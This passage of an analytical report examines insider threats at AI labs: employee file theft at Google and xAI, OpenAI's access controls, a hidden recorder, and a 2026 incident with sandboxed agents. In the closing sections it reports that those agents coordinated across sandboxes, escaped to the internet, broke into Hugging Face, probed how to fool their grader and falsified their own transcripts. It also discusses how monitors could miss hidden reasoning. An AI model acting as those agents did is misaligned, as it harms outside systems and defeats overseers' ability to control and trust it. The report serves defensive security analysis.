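| Admission, according to xAI | In meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, Li said he had taken files and tried to hide it |
| Court finding | The evidence was sufficient for a temporary restraining order |
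| Undecided in that order | Whether Li is liable for stealing trade secrets |

On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order that required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Li's lawyer had conceded that the court would issue an order but worried that parts of it would make Li incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The judge let Li object on that ground and asked both sides for written arguments.

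The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. It is unclear what has happened in the suit against Li since then.

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. Judge Lin dismissed that case for good on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Her ruling didn't settle whether Li copied the files. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports.

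### Where a control could have acted

| Control | Ding at Google | Li at xAI, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Compartment | Could have kept him out of chip designs that his GPU work didn't require | Little effect while his duties covered all the technology |
| Two-party rule | A second person would have had to approve each upload to a personal account, from May 2022 | The same, on 25 July 2025 |
| Egress limit | Almost none, since a few documents a day fit under any cap | Slight, since source code is much smaller than weights |
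| Faster review | An alert on the first upload, or a search of his history on 8 December 2023 | An immediate alert, or a check when he resigned on 28 July |

Compartmentalization would have helped more at Google than at xAI. If Ding's work didn't require the TPU documents, blocking his access to them would have protected up to three of the seven categories. Li may have needed his broad access when xAI had 20 engineers. A growing company can narrow such access as it hires specialists, but that means taking it away from people who have had it from the start.

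The two-party rule would have come closest to preventing the copying in both cases, if it had covered uploads to personal storage as well as the weights. An approver who saw hundreds of harmless requests a day might stop reading them, so a lab would do better to block personal storage by default and approve only exceptions. Neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen, but photographing 1,000 files takes much more effort than uploading them.

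Faster review would have done less to stop Li, because once the files were in his personal account, he could have copied them elsewhere within minutes. But if xAI had checked his logs when he resigned, it would have confronted him while he still worked there and before he signed the exit certificate. Even the weekly review that FedRAMP requires of cloud services would have revealed the copying by about his last day.

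### Six hundred false alarms a day

It may seem odd that software designed to catch thieves records a theft and nobody reacts. Simple arithmetic explains much of the problem.

If a lab has 3,000 staff who each make 200 logged accesses a day, it logs 600,000 events daily. An alarm that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events would produce about 600 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 12 analysts.

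Ding's 1,000 files over 346 days come to about three a day. Even if the alarm caught every one of them, only three of the day's 603 alerts would be real:

P(theft | alert) = 3 / (3 + 600) ≈ 0.5%

An analyst would typically dismiss about 200 false alerts for each real one, and might well dismiss the real one out of habit.

Compartments reduce the number of events that the alarm checks. Suppose 60 people are on the ALPINE list and each opens ALPINE files 20 times a day. The alarm checks 1,200 events a day and gives about 1.2 false alerts. With 20 compartments of this size, the lab would have 24 false alerts a day, which one analyst could check in four hours.

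A per-person baseline also helps. The software compares a person's total activity each day with their normal level and gives it one score, instead of scoring 200 accesses separately.

| What the alarm judges | Judgements per day | False alerts per day | Real alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every access by all staff | 600,000 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Every access to one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 | 3 | 71% |
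| One daily score for each employee | 3,000 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| One daily score for each compartment member | 60 | 0.06 | 1 | 94% |

The table uses the same error rate throughout and assumes that the thief always triggers the alarm. The second assumption favors daily scores, because a patient thief can keep each day's activity close to normal.

If an engineer saves an average of ten confidential files a day, with a standard deviation of four, an alarm set at four standard deviations above the average goes off at 26 files. An engineer who also stole three files a day would average 13 and would be very unlikely to set it off on any given day.

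Longer totals are better at exposing him. After n days he has taken 3n extra files. If his workload varies independently from day to day, the standard deviation of the total is only 4√n. The excess measured in standard deviations is therefore

3n / (4√n) = 0.75√n

which reaches four after about 28 days. On these assumptions, a thief who began on 21 May 2022, as Ding did, would have stood out by late June.

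Real work is less regular, and a new project can double an honest engineer's total for months. If the baseline keeps updating, the theft may become part of it and no longer stand out. The software also has to count an activity that distinguishes theft from ordinary work. Ding opened documents as part of his job, so a count of uploads to personal accounts would have been much more useful than a count of files read.

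Li's copying should have been easier to detect. According to xAI, it happened on a single day, shortly before Li resigned, and a daily baseline is good at catching a sudden jump. But the alert would have helped only if somebody had read it that day.

### What the logs did for investigators

Neither company's logs stopped the copying described in court, but they were very useful afterwards. Google's records showed investigators when Ding had uploaded files and which account he had used. The FBI could then seek a warrant to search that account and find the actual files. Prosecutors therefore had firmer evidence than the NSA had after Snowden's leaks, when the agency could count only the files he might have taken.

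The value of the files was still in dispute. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer. Miller (2026) reports that a defence expert thought some of the information would be valuable to competitors but couldn't be used to copy Google's data-centre technology. Each side chose its own experts, and a log of uploads can't show how valuable the files were.

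A log also cannot show what happened to a file later. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The theft convictions required intent to benefit someone other than Google. The prosecution could prove that from Ding's business plans, without showing that anyone in China had read a document. xAI had more difficulty in its suit against OpenAI. Discussing a worker accused of taking information to OpenAI, Judge Lin warned that xAI's theory came close to "imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

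Recovering the files depends even more on what happens outside the lab. The FBI seized Ding's devices before he could fly to Beijing, but he had held some of the files for up to 19 months and had spent almost five of those months in China. xAI identified an account from its logs but couldn't open it. The company alleges that Li changed the account's password on the day he received the demand letter and later said he had forgotten it. xAI says it then found accounts he hadn't disclosed, some containing xAI material.

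Google's investigators had accepted a signed promise of deletion, but Judge Lin barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

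## OpenAI: wide internal access and the recording-device case

OpenAI, where Li had accepted a job, had its own insider case a year later. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives met. OpenAI had restricted access to its model weights for years, but those restrictions don't cover what people say in meetings. The company says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed the weights.

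### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, its leading model at the time. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by *The Indian Express*. If so, one stolen staff account would have been enough to collect those details. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*.

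In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, so that OpenAI would in effect be doing China's research. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about whether his warnings played a part. No public evidence ties the 2023 hacker to China or any other state, so the intrusion supports his view that OpenAI was easy to enter, but not his specific concern about China.

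Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that other employees had raised similar worries with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these worries. All five sources are anonymous. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security.

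### Expiring permissions and approved destinations

A year after the intrusion, OpenAI described how it protected the supercomputers that train its models. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) treats unreleased weights as the most important asset on these machines. A service called AccessManager controls who can reach them:

1. A researcher searches AccessManager for the resource, such as the storage that holds a model's weights.
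2. GPT-4 suggests a specific role that would open it. Without this help, people may ask for a broad role that opens much else as well.
3. The approvers for that role decide. For weights, more than one person must agree.
4. The permission expires after a set period unless the researcher renews it.

The expiry date deals with a problem the NSA had, where privileged access accumulated until nobody could count the people who held it.

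OpenAI's research network also blocks outgoing traffic unless its destination is on an approved list. Anthropic announced a similar block on its computing clusters two years later. Such a list restricts where data can go, but not how much can leave. If it includes a cloud storage service where anyone can rent space, a thief could send a weight file there at full speed. A lab can slow this down with an egress limit, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention one.

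The 2024 description has other gaps. OpenAI allows exceptions to the rules when research requires them, with other controls to compensate, and it deliberately leaves out how it detects intruders. The description lists "algorithmic secrets" among the assets the research machines must protect, but the measures it describes in most detail concern weights. It covers only the research infrastructure, not the chat channels from which the 2023 hacker took information.

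OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the California and EU rules, adds encryption, "detailed logging" of access to weights, screening of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity. It names weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. Research methods are not on the list, which may be incomplete. The framework does not specify who reads the logs or how soon.

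In a separate statement for countries that want to host its models, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. This is weaker than a need-to-know rule, because a company could keep the promise while approving every engineer for access to most of its code on their first day.

### Projects discussed inside a "tent"

The July 2025 *Financial Times* report described a practice called "information tenting". Before staff discussed a secret project in a shared office space, they had to check that everyone listening had been admitted to its "tent". One such project was the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry while OpenAI was developing it in 2024. The newspaper also reported that some rooms opened only to people who scanned their fingerprints.

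A tent is a compartment with a codeword and a list of members, much like ALPINE in the invented lab. Unlike ALPINE, a tent relies on its members to enforce the rule in conversation, since software can't stop an unauthorized colleague from listening. The practice should still help protect algorithmic insights, which people often pass on by talking. But it works only if every listener is visible, so a hidden recorder in a room full of admitted people defeats it.

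OpenAI's own publications from 2025 are less specific. In February, OpenAI (2025) cited "significant investments" in safeguards against insiders. In March, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps would continuously simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Such tests could show how far an intruder could get from an ordinary employee's account, but OpenAI published no results.

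### One repository for most of the code

The five people who spoke to Reuters also said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo, and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

Working this way has practical benefits, and Google has long done it too. Suppose the invented lab keeps the code of its training team (ALPINE) and its data team (SUMMIT) in one repository. When an ALPINE engineer writes a faster data-loading program, the SUMMIT team can use it the next morning without asking. If an engineer changes a function that forty programs share, they can find all forty with one search and fix them in one update, so the teams don't end up with incompatible versions. New employees can learn from any team's working code.

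But programmers get access to a monorepo because of their job, not because a particular task requires it. Dr. Chen needs the data loader, and the same permission also gives her ALPINE's training recipe. With Git, the most widely used software for storing code, a user normally gets read access to a whole repository or none of it. Dr. Chen then copies the repository to her own computer along with its history, which may include files that a colleague deleted years ago.

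This also weakens the audit trail. The server records that Dr. Chen copied the repository, but not which files she later opens on her own machine. If ALPINE's recipe turns up at a competitor, investigators have a list of everyone who made a copy, which could be most of the engineering staff. Companies with very large repositories can use tools that fetch files only when someone opens them, or that hide some folders. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI uses these tools.

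The repository's size, density and complexity used to offer some protection, because an intruder might not have found anything useful before someone noticed. An intruder can now use AI agents to search it.

Suppose a repository has 50 million lines. Someone who read 5,000 lines a day would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to read it all. At 12 tokens per line, the repository contains 600 million tokens. A hundred agents that each read 2,000 tokens a second would finish in 50 minutes. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, this would cost $600. In practice, agents could search for promising terms first and read much less.

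An agent can also explain unfamiliar code, so the thief no longer needs to be an expert. A lab would find it hard to forbid AI search, because honest engineers gain just as much from it. Compartments enforced by software don't lose their value in the same way, because the software refuses an ALPINE file to an agent using a SUMMIT account, just as it would refuse the account's owner.

OpenAI replied that it keeps "much" of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as the weights. This doesn't necessarily contradict the five people's account. Some sensitive projects may have been in the monorepo while the most sensitive ones were elsewhere, and some of what the five described may be out of date. One of them said OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation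 on GitHub and Slack, but agreed with the company that it had since restricted access to sensitive work.

If the five people are right about the monorepo, its security was close to ISL1, the lowest of RAND's levels for insights. OpenAI's published controls on weights are much stricter.

### Hacktron AI's way in and the 2026 security sprint

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity company, used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. According to Hacktron, they then got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Neither company has explained how the researchers got from the accounts to the code, how much of it they could read, or whether OpenAI noticed them before they reported it.

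The size of an access list matters even if every employee is honest. Suppose each staff account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others. If 1,000 accounts can open a repository, the chance that an intruder gets in through at least one of them that year is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If only 60 accounts can open it, the chance is about 6%.

OpenAI had also started a large effort to repair its systems. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint that the company called a "code red". The sprint involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas, and took priority over everything except critical business operations.

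During the sprint, AI agents searched for flaws in OpenAI's software, tried to reproduce them in isolated copies of the services, and wrote repairs. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Follow-up checks showed that some repairs that engineers had added to the code were not yet running on all the machines, the kind of gap that outside inspectors had to find at the NSA.

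Repairing flaws makes it harder for outsiders like Hacktron's researchers to get in, but it doesn't reduce the number of employees who can read a file. OpenAI didn't mention narrowing access to the monorepo in its account of the sprint. After Reuters asked for comment on its November story, the company announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

Speed may explain why the broader access lasted. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. A monorepo avoids delays like Dr. Chen's two-day wait for a summary, which may be the kind DePue had in mind.

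### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small device in an executive conference room in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives used the room to discuss research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments, and to hold briefings with government officials.

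OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection. The hardware was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot. Prosecutors said in their complaint that Amazon listed the model for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*.

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Most of the public detail comes from an FBI agent's affidavit in the criminal complaint, which Gioino (2026) describes at length in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.

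| Date in 2026 | Event, according to the FBI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-August | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool which rooms hold six or more people and where external partners usually meet | Records of his queries |
| 24–30 September | An account linked to his wife asks a chatbot how to build an audio recorder, encrypt its memory card and add a second unit | Chatbot records, tied to Alfozan by shared identifiers and internet addresses |
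| 28 September | Someone installs the recorder, and Alfozan is near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. | Office cameras, and the date on which someone compiled the device's software |
| 30 September | Staff find the recorder | The device |
| 5 October | Alfozan enters the room and checks behind the television | A camera added after the discovery |
| 5 October | Security staff find a second board of the same make in a bag with his wallet and ID | Search of the bag |
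| 9 October | The FBI arrests him | |

No camera recorded the installation, because the room didn't have one at the time. Other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, which proves little on its own because he worked for the company. The second board in his bag and the footage of him looking behind the television are much stronger evidence. When he collected the bag the next day, he reported several items stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and headphones.

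It is still unclear whether the device recorded any conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. OpenAI and prosecutors say the contents were encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been". The charge doesn't require a successful recording, since the law also covers an attempt to intercept speech.

OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it, but did not explain how. It also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders elsewhere in the building, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors later reported finding similar electronic parts at his home. His phone held photographs of another recording device and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI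 engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a *Fortune* report.

### Alfozan's defence and the state of the case

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. The complaint does not allege that he spied for anyone, and it does not charge his wife.

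His lawyer, William Pernik, denies that the case involves foreign espionage. He has said that the allegations against his client are "wholly out of character", that prosecutors charged the client under a recording law and not as a foreign agent, and that people shouldn't draw conclusions from the client's nationality.

In a court filing on 18 October, described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted the recordings for his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, and said more serious charges might follow.

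The same materials describe other queries to OpenAI's internal tool, in which Alfozan allegedly looked for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". These searches are consistent with espionage, but also with an engineer hoping to do business with the Saudi participants in those meetings.

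The bail hearing was about whether Alfozan would flee. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had paid for. Pernik answered that Alfozan had booked his trip before the arrest, had lived in the United States for 15 years, and had a naturalization interview on 6 November. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail and promised not to give him travel documents.

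On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail. Prosecutors had not yet taken the case to a grand jury, and Alfozan had not entered a plea. The court set the next hearing for 6 November, the day of his planned interview.

OpenAI fired Alfozan and said that "at this time" it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The word "inappropriately" leaves open the possibility of authorized access to source code. If his job gave him access to the monorepo, he could have read other teams' methods there. The statement also doesn't mention research documents or internal discussions.

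### Which assets the controls covered

OpenAI's published controls get weaker the further an asset is from the weight file.

| Asset or channel | Control, as publicly described | Reported incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Several approvers, expiring permissions, approved destinations, logging | None |
| Most sensitive code | Separate repositories with strict access controls | None |
| Other code | Open to staff with code access | Hacktron AI's researchers, July 2026 |
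| Company-wide Slack channels | Open to all staff | Intrusion of 2023 |
| Meeting and room information | Internal AI tool answers staff queries | Alfozan's alleged searches |
| Speech in the executive room | Only executives and their assistants could book it | Recorder found on 30 September 2026 |

The known incidents suggest that intruders and insiders took the easier routes. The "None" entries don't prove that those controls work, because nobody has reported an attempt on the weights and OpenAI might not announce one.

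Neither an egress limit nor data loss prevention software would have stopped the recorder. Compressed speech uses about 16 kilobits per second, so an hour-long meeting fits into 7.2 megabytes. Even under the SL5 draft's hypothetical cap of one megabit per second, someone could send that recording out of the network in under a minute. They could also bypass the company's network by carrying the recording out on a memory card in a pocket. A 32-gigabyte card holds more than 4,000 hours of such audio.

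A locked door might have helped, but it is unclear whether the room was locked. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter, which may mean only that he couldn't book the room. His visit on 5 October doesn't show whether the room was normally locked, because OpenAI and the FBI were already working together and may have wanted to see who would come back.

The internal tool's records helped investigators, as the logs at Google and xAI did. OpenAI did not respond when Gioino asked whether the queries had alerted anyone before the device was found. A single question about rooms for six people looks harmless, and an alarm that reacted to it would give the security team too many false alerts. A series of questions about room sizes, outside partners and the executives who meet Saudi ministers is more unusual for an engineer, but as with Teixeira, someone would have had to see the whole series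 to notice.

OpenAI could also have limited the answers. A search tool that checks the user's access rights protects calendars and travel plans only if the company has restricted access to them, and many companies let all staff see them to make meetings easier to arrange. Executives' assistants need those details, but most engineers only need to know when a colleague is free.

The simplest ways to protect spoken conversations are physical, such as regular searches of sensitive rooms, locks that record who enters, and televisions without live USB ports. These cost far less than soundproofing, which RAND's experts disagreed about. OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, much sooner than Google or xAI found their copied files, but it hasn't disclosed whether staff found it during a search or by chance. A camera OpenAI then installed helped identify a suspect. If the company leaves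 the camera in place, it will also need an access list for the footage of executive meetings.

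## AI agents and AI tools inside the lab

Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool his questions about rooms and meetings. Labs also run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by writing code, running programs and opening files. An agent has authorized access that it could misuse, so it counts as an insider. But labs wrote their insider rules for people, who usually have one account, work at human speed and can go to prison.

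### Whose permissions an agent uses

Suppose an engineer on the ALPINE team asks an agent to find out why a training job is slow. It is easiest to let the agent work under her account, but then it can open everything she can, including her email and the training recipe. This violates need-to-know, which would limit the agent to what the task requires, in this case the job's code and performance records. The log also records the agent's actions under her name, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether she or the agent opened a file.

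The lab could instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. But if many agents share the account, it needs every permission that any of them might need, and the log doesn't show which agent acted or who gave it the task.

AI agents can also access files much faster than people. In the earlier false-alarm example, each employee made 200 logged accesses a day. An agent making 2,000 an hour would do as much in one hour as that employee does in ten working days. A permission that expires after an hour therefore restricts such an agent much less than it restricts a person, so a lab may also want to cap the number of files the agent can open.

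An agent can also gather material that no employee would have time to read. To forecast the lab's need for chips, an engineer might consult five documents, while an agent could read all 4,000 that its account has permission to open. Its summary might then reveal the date and size of a secret training run that none of the documents mentions.

### Assistants that can read more than their users

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant can bypass compartments if it has wider access than the people who use it. This can happen when a lab trains the assistant on all its code, or lets the assistant search all the code before answering.

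Suppose Dr. Chen, who has no access to ALPINE, starts writing a program to mix training data, and the assistant completes it with several lines from the ALPINE recipe. She wasn't looking for the recipe and may not know where the lines came from. Someone who had taken over her account could extract more of the recipe by starting to write other code that it is likely to contain. The ALPINE log would list only the assistant as having read the recipe.

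The RAND report cites a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers used in 2025 to extract source code and access keys from private repositories. This was a demonstration on a commercial product, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen inside labs.

The safeguards for models that handle classified documents also apply to AI agents and tools inside the lab. They include checking the user's access rights before a search and training only on material that all users may read.

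### The service that linked OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and intended the agents to work alone. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

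The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal package service that could fetch packages from the internet. Many agents had used the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had begun leaving each other notes on the service in May. They also exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

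OpenAI had tried to separate the agents from each other and from the internet, but both separations failed at this shared service. In the invented lab, ALPINE and SUMMIT could have separate servers and access lists and still have the same weakness if both installed packages from the same place. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to minimize or eliminate resources that compartments share.

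METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board in July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the program that scored them worked, so that they could fool it.

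Nobody had bribed or recruited these insiders. The SL5 draft relies on background checks and travel reports for staff, but there is no obvious equivalent for detecting a motive that comes from the task itself.

### Eleven days to the alert

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before it stopped the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
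| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to a security test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
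| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the package service | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, 54 days before the 19 July alert. After the rebuild, they reached the internet again on 8 July, 11 days before the alert. Hugging Face reacted faster, cutting off their access on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted secrets from its systems.

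Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees and admits that some should have triggered an earlier response. As in Teixeira's unit, some people had information that didn't reach the decision-makers, although nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI deliberately withheld it.

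The June alert was correct, and the responders explained it correctly. But scanning a network can look like normal work during a test of hacking skills, just as moving large numbers of files looked like normal work for Snowden. The responders found where the activity came from and treated that as a reason to let it continue.

On 19 July, OpenAI still didn't know that it had found the intruder that had broken into Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

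### What the records could reconstruct

METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and a copy of the message board. It had AI agents do most of the reading because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

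These records were enough to establish which agent started the main board, which agents assigned work, and when the group turned to Hugging Face. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which NIST requires in audit records. They had only approximate start and end times, so METR had to estimate when each action happened. Resets of the agents' virtual computers had also erased records of some activity.

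More seriously, about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Some agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could list one command when the computer had run another. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The two may be describing different records, or OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. A hash chain also protects entries only after they are stored.

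METR's AI analysts made mistakes as well. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is more positive about using AI in an investigation. A language model that sorts security signals helped expose the intrusion. AI agents then took hours, instead of the usual days, to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, reconstruct the timeline, and identify the credentials involved and the real damage. The company published no error rate for this work, so METR's experience is a reason for some caution.

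Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused the log analysis because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. An AI lab has even more reason to keep such analysis in-house, since a model that reads every compartment's logs has wider access than almost any employee.

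### Pausing a run while it is still going

Staff who read a log the next morning can reconstruct what an agent did overnight, but they cannot prevent it. OpenAI's response in August 2026 aimed to contain agents better and stop them sooner.

To improve containment, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had used it. It also began requiring stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, and began adding two independent layers of network controls so that one compromised service shouldn't open a route to the internet.

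The company already had monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but they weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes such monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring works in stages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*:

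1. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token.
2. If they find something unusual, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools, looking for data theft, for example, or attempts to evade safeguards.
3. A high-priority alert immediately pages security and research staff.
4. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity.

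In June, the responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the system had rated the alert as severe, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue. Tracing the activity to a legitimate test would not be enough.

An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its systems. A thief could also copy out the weight file from the earlier examples over an ordinary connection in that time. The rule therefore works best if the monitor flags an agent's preparations, or if an egress limit slows the copying. OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants automatic shutdown for all severe problems.

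OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But that estimate comes from testing them on an incident OpenAI already understood, after it had used hindsight to improve detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they are doing, as they did in July. METR found that those agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning. A model that left its plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

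OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to SecurityWeek. Monitoring agents that run on 10,000 chips would therefore take the equivalent of about 2,000 chips. False alarms are also more disruptive than they were for Google's or xAI's logs, because an alert that staff can't resolve in time halts a legitimate experiment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI already sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts, while people still make the high-impact decisions.

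A lab can also check an action before it happens. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review commands that need elevated permissions and block the risky ones or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

This amounts to two-party authorization with a model as the second party. Nevo's arithmetic applies to independent decisions, but copies of one model have the same weights and may fail in the same cases. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of cases and a copy of it must approve each action. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.04% of cases, but if they usually fail together, the figure could be close to 2%. In the July tests, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Using a different model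 as the reviewer should help, though both models involved in those tests joined the attack.

The approver also needs the authority to approve. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization.

### Which controls for agents have evidence behind them

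A lab could adapt its rules for people to AI agents by giving each agent its own identity and short-lived permissions, storing its logs where the agent can't access them, and naming a person responsible for it. The July incident supports some of these controls better than others, though it is a single case and not an experiment.

The evidence is strongest for keeping logs that agents can't write to. Some agents realized they could edit or delete records inside their own sandboxes, but concluded these weren't the records that counted. Investigators could base most of their account on transcripts stored elsewhere. The false entries suggest a lab must also protect the software that reports an agent's actions to the log. METR was slightly less confident about the message board because, before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it.

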